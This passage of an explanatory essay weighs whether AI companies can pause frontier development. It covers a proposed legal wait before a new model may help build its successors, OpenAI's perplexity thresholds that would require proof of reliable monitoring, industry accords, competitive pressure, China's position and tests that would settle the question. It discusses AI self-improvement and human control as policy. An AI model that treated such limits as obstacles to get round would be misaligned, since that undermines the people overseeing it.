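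He wants a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds AI. A much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help to develop its successors, except for safety work. Suppose each generation builds the next in half the time the last one took: 120 days, then 60, then 30. In theory, an unlimited number of generations would fit into 240 days. If each new model had to wait 75 days before starting, no more than about five could follow in a year, however fast they worked. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, which would allow about 26. The rule would work like Watt's governor, but a company could get around it by making many small improvements, each too small to trigger the wait.

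The same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said that it had paused in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

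To make progress visible, OpenAI proposes basing thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower number is better. Before crossing a threshold, a developer would have to show that it can still monitor its models reliably, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI has decided to publish its own figures over time. But perplexity depends on the text being predicted, so companies' figures are comparable only if someone independent runs the same test on all their models.

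Google does not seem to have slowed its releases. It brought out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The article is openly hostile to Amodei's plan, and a list of releases can't show whether Google delayed any training. Still, a company considering a long pause would worry about a competitor behaving this way.

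CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies in the accord agreed to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February, judging by the 120 days mentioned in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). None of this would slow a company with good controls, and the accord has no penalty for companies without them.

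### Could not, or would not?

The pauses of 2026 refute the strongest version of the claim, that a company in a race can't stop at all. OpenAI halted valuable work twice, and Anthropic put off a major training run even though nothing had gone wrong. Pausing set the companies back, but only to a limited extent. Mathur reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, an 11-day pause uses up about an eighth of its lead, and a six-week pause uses up nearly half. The loss may be smaller, because staff can keep improving their methods while the training run is on hold.

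The pauses may have been short because no company can stop alone for long, or because the companies had finished what they stopped to do. Many people take the short pauses as proof of the first explanation. 80,000 Hours argues that every week one company waits, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and researchers, so none wants to go first. Both companies' appeals for common rules fit this explanation. But OpenAI stopped in September to repair its security and resumed when it thought the repairs were done, so its short pause doesn't show that competition forced it to resume.

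The better evidence for competitive pressure is how companies act before they have resolved their safety questions. If the account of Astra's release is accurate, OpenAI went ahead even though testers could not vouch for the model. Anthropic's February policy explicitly makes a pause depend on the company's lead over its rivals. Both cases suggest that rivals' positions can outweigh a safety concern, but neither shows that the company would have failed by waiting.

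Some of the people in charge also don't want to stop. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", which are separate claims. A company that prefers to continue has not tested whether it could stop, and Butler's letter left the same question open. Anthropic also adds to the pressure it describes. Amodei concedes that its position at the front speeds up the field, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that its example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

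On the four conditions, AI falls somewhere between battleships and biological weapons. Few companies can train the most advanced models, just as few navies could build battleships. Large data centres are easy to see, but a better algorithm or the use of a model to develop its successor is not, which is why embedded evaluators matter. The expected gain from breaking an agreement is large, and larger still if a small lead helps to produce a bigger one. Existing models are a partial substitute for more powerful ones, since people could keep using them and finding new uses for them, but they would not provide the advantage of being ahead.

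A law could bind all the American companies at once, as Parliament bound the mills in 1847. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the usual objection that China would then take the lead. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. They learn from the outputs of American models and from methods that others have already proved. If American companies held back each release for six months, the Chinese laboratories would also have to wait for it.

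That would delay releases without slowing the growth of capabilities inside the laboratories. Limits on computing power would do both. They would also reduce the lead, but perhaps by less than people expect. If each step forward needs ten times as much computing power as the last, a company that gives up half its computers loses only about three-tenths of a step. ChinaTalk's estimates depend on guesses about what Chinese companies would have done without American models to learn from, and spies could still steal methods from unreleased models. Even so, the argument undermines the assumption that whoever slows down must lose. China, however, dismissed the American proposals as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

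Others doubt that a law would leave the right people in control. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, as objecting that Amodei's plan does nothing to align the officials who would hold the kill switch, and that large companies would write the rules. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who is investigating several AI companies, has likewise warned them against using safety to build a "moat" against competitors. These objections are reasons to draft the law carefully, but they also assume that it would work well enough for someone to want to control it.

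### What would settle it

The next evidence is due in January. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. If it extended the delay by six months while its rivals kept releasing models, and still had its researchers and customers afterwards, the claim that no company can stop alone would look much weaker. If it started training on time, outsiders would learn little unless they knew its standard for resuming and whether it had met it. A company that wants its pauses to count as evidence should therefore publish its conditions for resuming before it stops, and let the embedded evaluators say whether it has met them.

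If a company resumed with those conditions unmet and gave a competitor's progress as its reason, that would be the clearest case of competition overriding a decision to stop. It would still show only that one company had failed. Testing whether people can stop the process together requires a binding rule, inspectors and a penalty larger than the gain from a breach. If Congress passed such a law and progress slowed for several years at every company it covered, without foreign laboratories taking the lead, AI development would not be beyond control. If inspectors kept finding serious breaches that governments could not end, or if one foreign laboratory after another overtook those that complied, the case that AI development is beyond control would be much stronger than any case based on the events of 2026.
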